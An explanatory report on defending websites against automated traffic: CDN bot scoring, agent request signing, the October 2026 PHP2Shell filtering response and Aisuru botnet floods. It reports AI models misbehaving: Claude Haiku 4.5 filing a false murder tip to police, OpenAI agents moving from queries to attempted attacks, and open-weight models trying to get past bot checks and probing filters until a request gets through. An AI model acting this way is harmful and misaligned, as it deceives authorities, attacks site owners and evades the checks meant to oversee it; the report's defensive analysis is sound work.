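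In one of the Anthropic cases, which involved no break-in, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Tip forms are meant for strangers to fill in, and a filter that looks for attacks would have found nothing wrong with the request because the harm was in what the tip claimed.

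### How a CDN classifies a visitor

A CDN has a fraction of a second to decide how to handle a request, usually without knowing who sent it. It combines several kinds of evidence, starting with what it can check before the visitor does anything on the site.

The CDN first checks the **address reputation** of a request: which network owns the internet address it came from, and whether other customers' sites have had trouble from that address. An address in a data centre suggests a program, while one on home broadband suggests a person. Large CDNs can judge reputation better because they see the same address visiting many sites. But many people at a university or on a mobile network may share one address.

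The CDN next examines the **fingerprint** of the software. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and each browser does this in a characteristic way. The CDN can compare that list with the browser's stated name and version. It can also send a small script that reports how the browser draws graphics, which features it supports and whether a program is controlling it. A request labelled as Chrome is suspicious if it has the connection fingerprint of a scripting tool. An agent that operates a real copy of Chrome has a real Chrome fingerprint, so fingerprints are less useful against such agents than against simple scripts.

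After several requests, a visitor's behaviour helps to distinguish a person from a program. People pause, scroll and follow links, while a program may go through record numbers in order or request data without loading the page that displays it. The content-delivery network compares each visitor with the site's usual traffic. Cloudflare combines its evidence into a score from 1 to 99. A low score means that the visitor is probably automated, and each customer decides how to respond to different scores.

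If the evidence is mixed, the CDN can issue a **challenge**. Today this is usually a script that runs unseen in the browser, sometimes with a box to tick, and less often a picture puzzle. A visitor that passes receives a cookie, a small piece of data that lets it continue for a while without another test. Challenges delay everyone and exclude some people who use unusual browsers or assistive technology. They also stop harmless programs that cannot respond.

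A **rate limit** applies regardless of who the visitor is. The CDN counts requests from each address, session or account over a set period, and slows or refuses any above the limit. The 200,000 requests to the Department of Education averaged more than two a second over the day, so a fairly generous limit would catch them. The 899 requests to the Canadian archive were spread over two days and might not trip any limit.

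Both cases also show that an intermediary can hide who is behind a request. The requests reached the government sites through the web archive, so they carried the archive's address and connection fingerprint. The Department of Education could have limited or blocked the archive, but that would also have stopped it from preserving the department's pages. The archive was better placed to act because it could see who was submitting the requests.

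The content of a request can identify an attack better than its origin can. A web application firewall with suitable rules could have blocked the 13 attacks on the Canadian archive and let the other 886 requests through. But the agent could have tried a fourteenth attack without consequence unless the firewall also logged the earlier attempts and cut the agent off.

### Agents that act for real people

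These methods were developed to separate people from bots, which sites mostly don't want. Sites made exceptions for a few useful bots, such as search engines' crawlers. An agent that looks up a timetable or fills a shopping basket for someone fits neither group. It is a program, but blocking it turns away a customer the site wants.

How a CDN classifies an agent can depend more on where the agent runs than on what it does. An agent in a browser on someone's laptop shares that person's IP address, cookies and browser fingerprint, so it can look human, while the same agent doing the same task from a company's data centre looks like a bot.

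Companies disagree about whether an AI agent acting for a user must identify itself to the sites it visits. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser whose agent can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself and to respect Amazon's decision on whether to admit it. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user has the user's permissions and need not identify itself. Perplexity's position protects people's freedom to choose their own software, but it leaves sites unable to tell a customer's agent from a thief's.

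The incidents of 2026 suggest that even a perfect test of whether a visitor is human would be of limited use. At the Department of Education, agents went from odd but harmless queries to an attempted attack in about 40 seconds. They were programs throughout, and the site let anyone fetch its statistics. The department needed to know when the agents stopped requesting data and started probing the site for weaknesses, and which organization was running them, so that it could complain to someone.

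### Signing a request

The usual ways for a well-behaved bot to identify itself are weak. It can state its name in the request, but any other program can state the same name. Its operator can publish a list of the addresses it uses, but cloud addresses change hands and several services may share one. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025 and engineers are developing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main body for internet standards, replaces these with a cryptographic signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing web requests. It works as follows:

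1. The operator of the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website. No central authority issues the key. The operator's control of its domain name is what ties the key to the operator.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short text that includes the name of the site it is visiting, the time and an expiry time. It attaches the signature and a pointer to the public key.
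3. The site, or its CDN, fetches the public key and tests the signature against it. Only someone with the private key could have made a signature that passes. The site also checks that the signature names this site and has not expired, which stops a thief from using a copied signature elsewhere or much later.
4. The site applies its own rules for that operator. It may let the agent in, limit it to some pages or a certain number of requests, or refuse it.

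A valid signature identifies only the agent's operator. Anyone can register a domain name and publish a key there, so a signature from an unknown domain is not evidence of good intentions. The signature also does not show what the agent's task is or whether a user approved it. If OpenAI's agents had signed their requests in June, any attack they attempted would also have carried a valid signature.

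It would still have been useful, because the Australian bodies could have identified OpenAI from their own logs and contacted it in June, without waiting for a search of 50 petabytes. But they would first have had to notice that something was wrong, and they did not.

### What revoking a key would achieve

If an operator loses control of an agent or a thief copies the operator's private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its website. Sites then stop accepting signatures made with the private key, though a CDN with a stored copy of the public key may accept them until that copy expires. A CDN can also act alone by dropping the operator from its list of approved agents, which would take effect for all its customers that rely on the list.

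Revoking an agent's signing key is a weaker measure than revoking the stolen tokens at Hugging Face, which locked the intruder out. The agent can still send the same request without a signature, and the site will treat it like any other unidentified visitor. Revocation contains the agent only where sites can recognize unsigned automation and refuse it.

Revoking a key can also affect too many people. If a company uses one key to sign for a million users' agents, revoking it to stop one rogue agent makes the others unrecognizable too. With a separate key for each customer or task, a revocation would affect far fewer agents, but sites could also track each customer from visit to visit.

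### Who signs

Companies that run agents on their own servers, where a private key is easy to guard, adopted signing first. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent started signing its requests in 2025. In August of that year, Cloudflare created a category for signed agents. Its first members included ChatGPT's agent and Browserbase's hosted browsers, which customers use to run agents. That autumn, Amazon enabled agents using its cloud browser to sign their requests and added signature checks to its web application firewall. Visa used the same method in a protocol for agents that shop.

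Delegated and personal agents, which Cloudflare discussed in posts in November 2026, are a harder case. An agent that signs requests on someone's own computer needs a key there, where the owner or any malicious program can copy it. The software's maker could keep the key and sign each request remotely, but would then learn which sites its users' agents visit. A signature that identifies only the maker also does not prove that an account's owner asked the agent to use the account. The site needs separate permission from the owner for that, ideally limited to certain actions and with an expiry date.

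### The agent that does not sign

Criminals have no reason to sign their requests. Signing by OpenAI would not have reliably identified the agents of May and June either, because many of their requests went through a scanner or an archive, and a signature on the final request would have been that intermediary's. Identifying the original sender would require every service along the way to pass on a verified identity, but the free tools the agents used were built for anyone to use without an account.

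Models with downloadable weights raise the same difficulty. An October 2026 volunteer report in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families trying to get past bot checks during runs of public tests. The report did not establish that any succeeded. Whoever runs an agent has to sign its requests. Z.ai, which makes GLM, cannot sign for a stranger who has downloaded its weights or revoke that stranger's key.

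A site could refuse all unsigned automation, but it would have to recognize that automation using only the same addresses, fingerprints and behaviour as before. An agent that passes for a person would get in without a signature. Requiring a signature from every visitor would close this gap but would also block every ordinary browser.

Signatures are still useful because a site that can recognize the agents it wants can challenge other automated traffic more strictly, with less risk of turning away a customer. How much this helps depends on how many legitimate operators sign. While few do, a strict rule against unsigned agents mostly produces false positives.

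### Objections about privacy and gatekeeping

Many people send an agent to a website so that they don't have to identify themselves. If each agent had its own lasting key, sites could recognize it at every visit and share what they had recorded about it, much as advertisers do with cookies. Having agents sign requests in their operator's name avoids most of this, because the signature shows only that a request came from one of the operator's many users.

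An issuer could check an agent once and give it a batch of anonymous tokens, each good for one request. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing their final form, so it cannot later work out whose token a site received. The site learns that some trusted issuer vouched for the visitor, and the size of the batch limits how many requests the agent can make. But the same secrecy protects an agent that misbehaves, because in the basic design a site cannot tell the issuer which customer to cut off.

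The other objection is that someone has to decide which signatures to accept. In 2025 critics of Cloudflare's signed-agent category argued that a company that handles traffic for so many websites should not keep the list of approved agents. A large AI company can get onto such a list easily. A small archive or a student with a home-made agent may never get an answer, and any of them could lose access to thousands of sites through one company's mistake. Cloudflare also sells bot protection, so it gains when website owners grow wary of unknown agents.

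Defenders of the scheme reply that the protocol is open. Any operator can publish a key, any site can check it, and Cloudflare's customers can set their own rules. This addresses the worry about the technology better than the worry about power, because most site owners will never write a rule for a particular agent, so in practice the CDN's default settings decide which agents get in. Several independent lists, published criteria and a quick appeal process would make those defaults less dangerous. Public bodies have more reason to be careful, because a citizen who cannot use a government website may have nowhere else to go. They could leave public data open to unsigned agents at a modest rate and require identification only for heavy use, or offer the whole dataset as a download, which would have prevented most of the 200,000 requests to the Department of Education.

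## The PHP flaws of October 2026: filtering attacks before websites are repaired

A CDN can block a request based on its contents even when it cannot tell who sent it. That ability became important on October 21, 2026, when the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages, and an estimated 70% of websites run on it. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Each server's operator had to install a fixed version, but a CDN could filter out attacks for all its customers at once.

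The flaws were in PHP itself, so changing a site's content or add-ons did not help. Researchers ran commands on test servers set up for WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for building websites, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). They also showed that an attacker could read passwords and access keys from a server's memory. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026) lists every version since PHP 5.4, from 2012, as affected.

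### The leak and the first attempts

Security researchers reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of PHP's maintainers had already known of the problem for two years.

Software projects normally keep a serious flaw secret until they can publish the fix, but word of the PHP flaws got out early. Before the fixes were ready, website owners were sharing settings that might reduce the danger. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) lists some of them. One setting blocked a whole class of ordinary requests, so some forms would stop working. When someone suggested that a different setting might be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP".

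Much of the evidence about attacks comes from decoy servers, which security firms put online to attract and record them. The dates below are based on Amazon's decoys, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 12, 21:03 | PHP reserves numbers for the two flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities |
| October 17 | An attempted attack reaches Amazon's decoys |
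| October 20, 21:57 | A request resembling an attack reaches OffSeq's decoys |
| October 21, 03:02 | Cloudflare's protective rules take effect |
| October 21, 08:36 | GreyNoise's decoys first record related activity |
| October 21, 13:48 | The first flaw's entry appears in the public catalogue |
| October 21, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fixes |

These firms give different dates for the first attempt because a decoy records only what reaches it. Amazon's sighting is the most worrying because it came days before the news broke, which means somebody outside the project already knew enough to try an attack. That person may have heard about the flaws or found them independently, perhaps with an AI model like those the researchers used.

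Some website owners did not want to rely on a filter or a change of settings. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Closing a site to the public protects it from attacks over the web, but it also turns every visitor away. For many sites, that was a reasonable trade-off for the few hours when the flaw had leaked and there was no fix.

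### What attackers achieved

The emergency became known as "Black October", and Irei asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. Some coverage did exaggerate. Ferreira's headline described an attack that "ravages servers", but the confirmed damage was much smaller.

Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reported millions of attempts to exploit the flaws by October 22. But Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, cited dozens of experts who said that none had succeeded by October 23. Most of the attack programs in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions. Ordinary servers place data at unpredictable positions in memory, which makes this kind of flaw hard to exploit. The security company VulnCheck had developed a way around that protection, so it was only a temporary barrier.

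Two security firms withdrew reports of successful attacks. Sophos changed its account to a "small number of failed exploitation attempts". Palo Alto Networks' research division had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but said two days later that it could not confirm how the intruder got in (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

Firmer evidence came on October 24, when Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, reported that attackers had taken control of several decoys. On October 26, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaws to its list of those under active attack and gave federal agencies three days to act. GreyNoise counted 209,276 attempts on its decoys between October 21 and 28, with two confirmed successes, both from one address. By October 29, it had seen at least six successes.

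*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) summarizes the security company Dream's account of the most serious campaign. A suspected Chinese group found about 19,000 firewalls of one brand exposed to the internet and narrowed them to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. It broke into 24 of them, mostly on October 23 and 24, by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the total as 25 servers. On 22 of the firewalls, the attackers only left a way to return. They went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government.

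Dream found traces of Claude Code, DeepSeek and the Chinese model Kimi. The attackers seem to have used AI, but the traces do not establish that AI agents chose and carried out most of the steps.

The difficulty of building a reliable attack explains the lack of mass break-ins better than the speed of the response does. Quick repairs can't explain the first days. On October 22, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on vulnerable versions and about one million on fixed ones, though those figures probably overstate the danger because some suppliers repair old software without changing its version number. When the flaws leaked, nobody could have counted on a reliable attack being hard to build. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, warned that attackers were already scanning for vulnerable servers and could have lists of targets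 ready for a working attack.

### Which firms could shield their customers

Cloudflare's rules took effect about 11 hours before the scheduled release of the fixes. They applied by default, and Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists them for both free and paid plans. This mattered for small companies. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that large organizations were patching immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget would suffer most.

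It is less clear whether PHP had warned Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2026) says it deployed its PHP rules before public disclosure, which would fit a private warning. But EconoTimes reports that the company acted after seeing traffic aimed at the flaws, and news of them had leaked by then. Ten minutes after the scheduled release, Cloudflare announced a new kind of filter that its PHP rules used. That suggests more than one night's preparation, though Cloudflare may have been developing the filter anyway.

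Amazon could offer early evidence, but it did not publish its October 17 sighting until October 22, when the fixes were already out. It may have recognized the request only in hindsight, because decoys collect a lot of malformed traffic and few people yet knew what to look for. If Amazon had understood the request immediately and shared it, PHP could have released the fixes sooner and CDNs could have written rules days earlier.

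Hosting companies that manage PHP for their customers can install the fixed version on many sites themselves, which is a more lasting solution than filtering. Makers of other products also had to issue repairs. Cisco and Oracle both found PHP2Shell in equipment and software they sell, including products that customers might not think of as websites.

### From an attack to a rule

To write a WAF rule, engineers need to know how a hostile request differs from a normal one. They can learn this from the software's developers, from captured attacks or from the fix. In February 2019, Drupal announced a severe flaw one day before releasing its fix. Cloudflare's engineers studied the fix as soon as it came out, worked out which attacks it was meant to stop, and wrote rules against them (Cloudflare, 2019). Defenders have to be quick because attackers can study the same fix.

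Suppose a photo site crashes when someone uploads a file with a name longer than 1,000 characters. A narrow rule that blocks only the exact name used in the first known attack would almost never stop a real customer, but an attacker could get past it by changing one letter. A broader rule could block every name over 1,000 characters, or over 500 to be safe. Broadening the rule catches more variants of the attack but risks blocking more customers who use unusually long file names.

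Engineers test the rule on samples of attacks and ordinary traffic. They may then release it in **logging mode**, in which the CDN records every match but lets the request through. Cloudflare separates detection from blocking so that its staff and customers can see what a rule would have stopped. On November 18 it released six rules for another flaw, Java4Shell, in logging mode because of the risk of false positives. Customers who worried more about an attack than about false positives could set the rules to block. In one non-emergency case, Cloudflare announced a new rule a week before releasing it in logging mode, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes.

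A rule in logging mode records attacks without stopping them, so for PHP2Shell Cloudflare used rules that blocked. Once engineers approve a rule, the CDN copies it to its servers around the world. This can take seconds or minutes, and no website has to restart. A faulty change spreads just as fast, and an emergency filter change at Cloudflare has caused an outage.

The new filter Cloudflare announced on October 21 examines a request together with the website's reply. Cloudflare says this can reveal successful attacks and exposed data that checking the request alone would miss. Antipov (2026), in *Хакер уже внутри, но секреты ещё можно спасти*, compares it to slamming the door on the way out. If an odd request produces a reply with data that no visitor should receive, the CDN can withhold the reply. For PHP2Shell, this offered a second chance to protect passwords and keys, although it cannot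 undo a command the server has already run.

Filtering leaves the flaw on the server. If the owner switches off the filter or moves to another CDN, or if an attacker finds a way around the filter, the server is as vulnerable as before. Owners of old sites may depend on the filter the longest, because PHP no longer provides standard updates for version 8.1 and earlier. They must get a patched copy from another supplier or move to a newer version, which may break their site.

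### What a tiny error rate costs

Cloudflare handled an average of about 81 million web requests per second in 2025, according to its review of that year. Because nearly all requests are legitimate, a rule that inspects every one affects many people even if its error rate is very small. At the same error rate, a rule that inspects only one request in a hundred, such as those sent to a certain kind of form, makes about a hundredth as many errors.

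| Requests inspected | Legitimate requests lost at one error in 100,000 | Legitimate requests lost at one error in a million |
|---|---|---|
| All 81 million per second | 810 per second, or 70 million a day | 81 per second, or 7 million a day |
| One in a hundred | About 8 per second, or 700,000 a day | About 1 per second, or 70,000 a day |

A rule can therefore be 99.999% accurate on legitimate traffic and still block more legitimate requests than hostile ones. Suppose attackers send five million hostile requests in a day and the rule catches them all. If the rule runs across all traffic and wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 100,000, it blocks 14 legitimate requests for every hostile one. An error rate of one in a million reduces that to 1.4.

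The harm depends on where the errors fall. If they are scattered, a visitor who loses one page can reload it. But a rule tends to make the same mistake on the same unusual request, so the errors may all fall on one company's payment page, which then fails for everybody.

Checking replies as well can reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked. If the first check wrongly flags one in 100,000 legitimate requests, and the second wrongly confirms one in a thousand of those errors, the combined error rate is one in 100 million. Across all of Cloudflare's traffic, that is less than one legitimate request blocked per second. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. A rule that blocks only when both checks flag a request will also miss any attack that leaves no trace in the reply.

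To be 95% confident that a rule wrongly matches fewer than one in a million legitimate requests, engineers need to test it on about three million randomly chosen legitimate requests without a single match. Cloudflare handles that many requests in about 0.04 seconds, but a person or program must still decide whether each match was an attack or a customer. Some legitimate requests, such as those for a company's month-end accounts, also appear only on certain days, and engineers with 11 hours or less cannot wait for them.

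### Attacks that the filter misses

On October 27, Cloudflare invited researchers to try to bypass its PHP protections through its bug bounty program. It revised its filtering rules on October 28, October 30 and November 3 in response to their reports. The original rules probably had gaps, and it was better for invited researchers to find them than for attackers to do so.

AI agents make such gaps easier to find. Cloudflare observes that once a model has identified a filter, it will test what gets blocked and rewrite its request until one version gets through. Blocking the agent's address helps only briefly. GreyNoise saw PHP2Shell activity from 414 addresses, some of them in Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, where blocking a range of addresses would also cut off legitimate customers. *Reputation Radar #17* advises treating the addresses behind the earliest attempts as a reason to investigate,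 rather than blocking them on reputation alone.

A rule for one flaw may also not protect against the next. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new PHP flaw that made a similar attack possible again. Three days earlier, Cloudflare had released rules for all its customers against a flaw in Ruby, another programming language for websites. Some flaws cannot be filtered at all because attacks on them look too much like normal use. According to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities*, this was true of several flaws in these two popular tools for building websites.

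Most websites had no CDN to filter attacks. Even a Cloudflare customer is exposed if its server accepts direct connections. The internet-wide scans that Hutchins described are a particular danger to such servers, because a scanner that works through IP addresses bypasses the filter.

The firewalls in Dream's report had a similar weakness. They were exposed directly to the internet, so the attack would not have passed through a CDN in front of the victim's public website. Only a firewall's owner or maker could repair it, and the attackers needed just two or three days after the fixes came out to mount an attack.

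### Whom to tell before the fix is ready

A software project can give CDNs more time by telling them about a flaw in advance. WordPress did this with two serious flaws, according to Molteni, Choi and colleagues in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*. This let Cloudflare prepare rules before the public announcement and apply them for both free and paying customers. Cloudflare had little notice of the React and Next.js flaws, and was still working out which rules were safe when the flaws became public.

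But everyone who learns of a flaw can leak it, by accident or on purpose. Suppose each organization told in advance has a 2% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with five organizations and about 64% with 50. The real figures are unknown, and one careless firm may be far riskier than ten careful ones, but each additional organization told increases the risk.

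The benefit grows much more slowly. By W3Techs' count, Cloudflare is in front of about a quarter of all websites, and its main rivals add less than 2% each. On these numbers, a project should tell very few CDNs. Large hosting companies may deserve priority over smaller CDNs because they can prepare to repair their customers' sites as well as filter attacks.

A short list unfairly gives the largest CDN another advantage over its competitors, because customers will prefer a company that learns of flaws first. Other early-access schemes, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing, have the same problem. Websites without a CDN fare worst, because a leak endangers them and the early filter does not protect them.

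The filter can also give away part of the secret. Once it starts blocking, an attacker can send many harmless variations of a request, see which ones are blocked and guess what the rule matches. A project could ask CDNs to keep their rules in logging mode until the fix is ready. The CDNs would then have time to find false positives without revealing the rules to outsiders, and they could switch to blocking early if they saw a real attack.

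A shorter period of secrecy would help in every case. PHP reserved the catalogue numbers nearly nine days before it released the fixes, and the first known attempt came about halfway through that period. Developers need some of that time to write and test a repair, because a bad update to PHP could break millions of sites. But if researchers can find such flaws with AI models that anyone can buy, others can find them too, and each extra day of secrecy protects websites less than it used to.

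## The Aisuru botnet: absorbing floods or stopping them at the source

A web application firewall does little for a website whose connection is already full of junk traffic, because legitimate requests never reach it. Carriers and traffic-scrubbing services have to handle these floods. In 2025 and 2026 they faced the largest on record, many of them from Aisuru, a botnet (a large group of compromised devices directed by one operator).

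Aisuru's attacks are automated but not necessarily AI-driven. Its operators, or customers who rent part of the botnet, pick a target, and the infected devices carry out fixed commands. The case is still relevant to AI-driven attacks because it shows how much hostile traffic networks can stop, how fast they must stop it, and who bears the cost.

### The size of the floods

Aisuru appeared in 2024 and descends from Mirai, a botnet whose creators leaked its code in 2016. It infects mostly home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders that run outdated software or still have their factory settings. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) also lists firewalls and rented cloud machines among the infected devices. The Chinese security company XLab, cited by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), said that one of Aisuru's operators had broken into the site that the router maker Totolink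 uses to distribute updates.

Nobody knows exactly how many devices were in Aisuru. XLab put the number at about 300,000 in September 2025. Cloudflare estimated 500,000 in December, but *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) gave one to four million. Changing IP addresses probably explain part of the gap. The American carrier Lumen (2026) detected 2.9 million Aisuru addresses over the whole of 2025, but only about 31,500 on an average day, not counting those it classed as Aisuru proxies.

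Floods of this size are measured in terabits, or trillions of bits, per second (Tbps). In October 2025, Cloudflare stopped one that peaked at 29.7 Tbps and lasted 69 seconds (Paganini, 2025, *Cloudflare mitigates record 29.7 Tbps DDoS attack by the AISURU botnet*). A flood in November reached 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds, according to Cloudflare figures reported by The Hacker News (2026). That flood still appears to be the largest on public record.

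On October 24, an attack on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, sent 15.72 Tbps of traffic to a single address in Australia. Whalen (2025), in *Defending the cloud*, reports more than 500,000 source addresses and nearly 3.64 billion packets per second, but gives no duration. Whalen called it the largest attack ever observed in the cloud, though Microsoft later told SecurityWeek that it meant the largest against Azure.

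### Absorbing a flood near the target

Cloudflare absorbs floods by spreading them over many data centres. All of them announce the same internet addresses, and routers send each packet to the one closest in network terms. Traffic from a botnet scattered around the world therefore reaches many data centres, and each discards the part it receives. In the 29.7 Tbps flood, data centres in 113 countries absorbed the traffic.

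Cloudflare (2026) puts its total capacity at 500 Tbps in more than 330 cities. The record flood would take up about 6% of that, or 95 gigabits per second in each city if it were spread evenly. In practice the load is uneven. If most infected devices are in one country, the sites there receive most of the flood and can run out of capacity while others are nearly idle.

**Scrubbing** services protect networks that don't normally sit behind such a company. When a flood starts, the service announces a new route that brings the customer's traffic to its data centres. Machines there discard the packets that look like part of the flood and send the rest to the customer. Some customers send their traffic through the service all the time, and others switch it on only during an attack. Switching can take minutes, so a 35-second flood may end before the traffic is rerouted.

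The capacity to absorb floods is expensive. Netscout, which sells this kind of protection, announced in July 2026 that it was raising its scrubbing capacity to 33 Tbps (Kerner, 2026, *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*). That is only 5% more than the record flood, and all customers under attack at the same time must share it. Robert Coelho, who has spent years protecting game servers, told KrebsOnSecurity that a defender now needs to spend at least a million dollars a month on network capacity alone. Attackers can rent part of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, according to Yoachimik and Pacheco.

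Large networks have mostly coped. The international carrier Arelion said it absorbed hundreds of Aisuru attacks a day with limited disruption to customers, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Smaller firms fared worse. On October 8, 2025, an attack of more than 15 Tbps hit TCPShield, which protects over 50,000 Minecraft servers. TCPShield connected to the internet through the hosting company OVH. OVH's network survived, but after weeks of congestion in Miami, the company told TCPShield to leave.

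### Null routes, shared filters and forged addresses

A carrier that can't absorb a flood may discard all traffic to the victim with a null route. This protects the carrier's other customers but takes the victim offline for everyone who reaches it through that carrier, which is what the attacker wanted. Null routing can still be the right decision if the flood would otherwise take down a thousand other customers.

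The carrier can instead null-route the addresses that are sending the flood. The victim stays online, but the household behind each blocked address may lose its connection, because the router also discards its legitimate traffic. Lists of addresses also go out of date. Cloudflare found that 74% of the attacking addresses it first analysed were active for two days or less. The botnet then became more stable, and by October 9 addresses that had attacked before accounted for nearly 87% of the traffic, so a list would have worked better.

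A more precise method is **Flowspec**, which lets one router send filter rules to others over the system they use to exchange routes. A rule can match traffic by destination, type, port (a number that directs traffic to a particular program) or packet size, and it can discard, redirect or slow the matching traffic. A carrier could use Flowspec to stop a flood several networks away from the victim, if those networks accept its rules.

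Aisuru makes such rules harder to write. The 29.7 Tbps flood hit an average of 15,000 ports every second, so a rule that listed the targeted ports would soon be useless. An ordinary website needs only a few kinds of traffic, so it is easier to write a rule that allows those and discards the rest, whatever ports the attacker chooses. A game server is harder to protect because players' traffic may be the same type as the flood. Routers can also hold only a limited number of rules. Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, warns network operators to exempt critical systems in case a rule is too broad.

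**Source-address checks** block packets with forged source addresses. The sending machine fills in the source address on each packet and can put a false one there. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to public servers with the victim's address as the source, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. A carrier can prevent this by checking, where each customer's line joins its network, that outgoing packets carry an address belonging to that customer.

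These checks don't stop Aisuru, whose devices flood the target directly. But Dobbins says Aisuru's devices cannot forge addresses, partly because most are on networks that already check source addresses. The addresses in an Aisuru flood are therefore real, and each carrier can work out which of its customers has an infected device. Other networks still let out the forged packets that reflection attacks rely on. Reflection attacks that abuse corporate directory servers grew by 580% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026). They almost vanished in the third quarter, while reflection through domain-name servers rose by 215%.

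### What happened inside the access networks

In the autumn of 2025, attacks aimed at others also harmed some access networks, the carriers that connect homes to the internet. Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the Australian provider that protects TCPShield, gave KrebsOnSecurity logs of the October 8 attack. Eleven of the 20 largest sources were American internet providers. Among these, AT&T's customers sent the most traffic, followed by those of Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon. Ferguson said he had seen 500 gigabits per second come through Comcast's network alone, which he thought was enough to slow the connections of customers with no infected devices.

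Comcast replied that its network was "not experiencing impacts" and could handle the traffic. A big carrier may well have enough spare capacity. But Dobbins, an engineer at Netscout, says outgoing floods of more than 1.5 Tbps seriously disrupted several broadband operators. Floods of over four billion packets per second overwhelmed line cards, the parts that connect a large router to its links, and cut off traffic unrelated to the attack. Netscout sells equipment to prevent this, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but Ferguson, who works for a different company, described the same thing.

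Most carriers have prepared for incoming floods, but Dobbins says many have no equivalent system for outgoing ones and wants carriers to give both the same priority.

### How far throttling would reduce a flood

Suppose that 300,000 infected devices each send 100 megabits per second, for a total of 30 terabits per second. That rate per device is realistic, since 29.7 Tbps from 300,000 devices is 99 megabits per second each, though from 500,000 devices it would be only 59. Now suppose that some carriers cap each infected device's outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second.

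| Share of devices with a cap | Sent by uncapped devices | Sent by capped devices | Total flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 Tbps | 0 | 30 Tbps |
| Half | 15 Tbps | 1.5 Tbps | 16.5 Tbps |
| Nine-tenths | 3 Tbps | 2.7 Tbps | 5.7 Tbps |
| All | 0 | 3 Tbps | 3 Tbps |

Capping half the devices shrinks the flood by 45%, and capping nine-tenths shrinks it by 81%. In the second case, the uncapped tenth sends more than half of the remaining traffic. Carriers that refuse to take part therefore account for a larger share of the remaining flood as others join.

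A large scrubbing service could easily absorb a flood of 5.7 Tbps, but it would still overwhelm an unprotected target. Cloudflare says that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline. To hold 300,000 devices to that combined rate, every carrier would have to cap each device at a third of a megabit per second, too slow for a decent video call. The attacker could also recruit more devices. With nine-tenths of them capped, about 1.6 million devices would bring the flood back to 30 Tbps. Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru, had spread to more than two million by January 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

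The cap also has to take effect automatically, because Cloudflare saw Aisuru's floods reach full strength almost instantly and stay at their peak for 30 to 70 seconds. A carrier could cap known infected lines in advance, or have its equipment cap a line when it suddenly sends a large amount of traffic to one destination. A permanent cap of 10 megabits per second wouldn't disrupt video calls, but uploading a 50-gigabyte backup would take 11 hours instead of just over one. Capping only the traffic to the target would avoid that delay.

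### Why carriers have little reason to pay

A carrier that serves 5% of the devices and acts alone would reduce the flood in this example from 30 Tbps to 28.65 Tbps, a difference the victim would hardly notice. The carrier would have to buy monitoring equipment for the edges of its network and answer calls from customers about slow connections. Few of those customers will have heard of Aisuru or suspect that their camera is the cause, and some may move to a competitor that doesn't intervene. Most of the benefit would go to the target, which is probably another company's customer.

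Charter's reply to KrebsOnSecurity fits this pattern. The company said it monitors attacks in both directions and acts where possible, but it also encouraged customers to buy trustworthy devices, install security tools and keep their software up to date. The advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to people who don't know that anything is wrong.

Carriers have less excuse than they used to for not knowing which addresses on their networks take part in attacks. Cloudflare gives them a free list of the ones it has seen, and more than 800 networks have signed up. Traffic in the October 2025 flood came from an average of 17,000 networks each second. Still, judging by Ferguson's logs, a few large carriers could make a big difference without waiting for the thousands of others.

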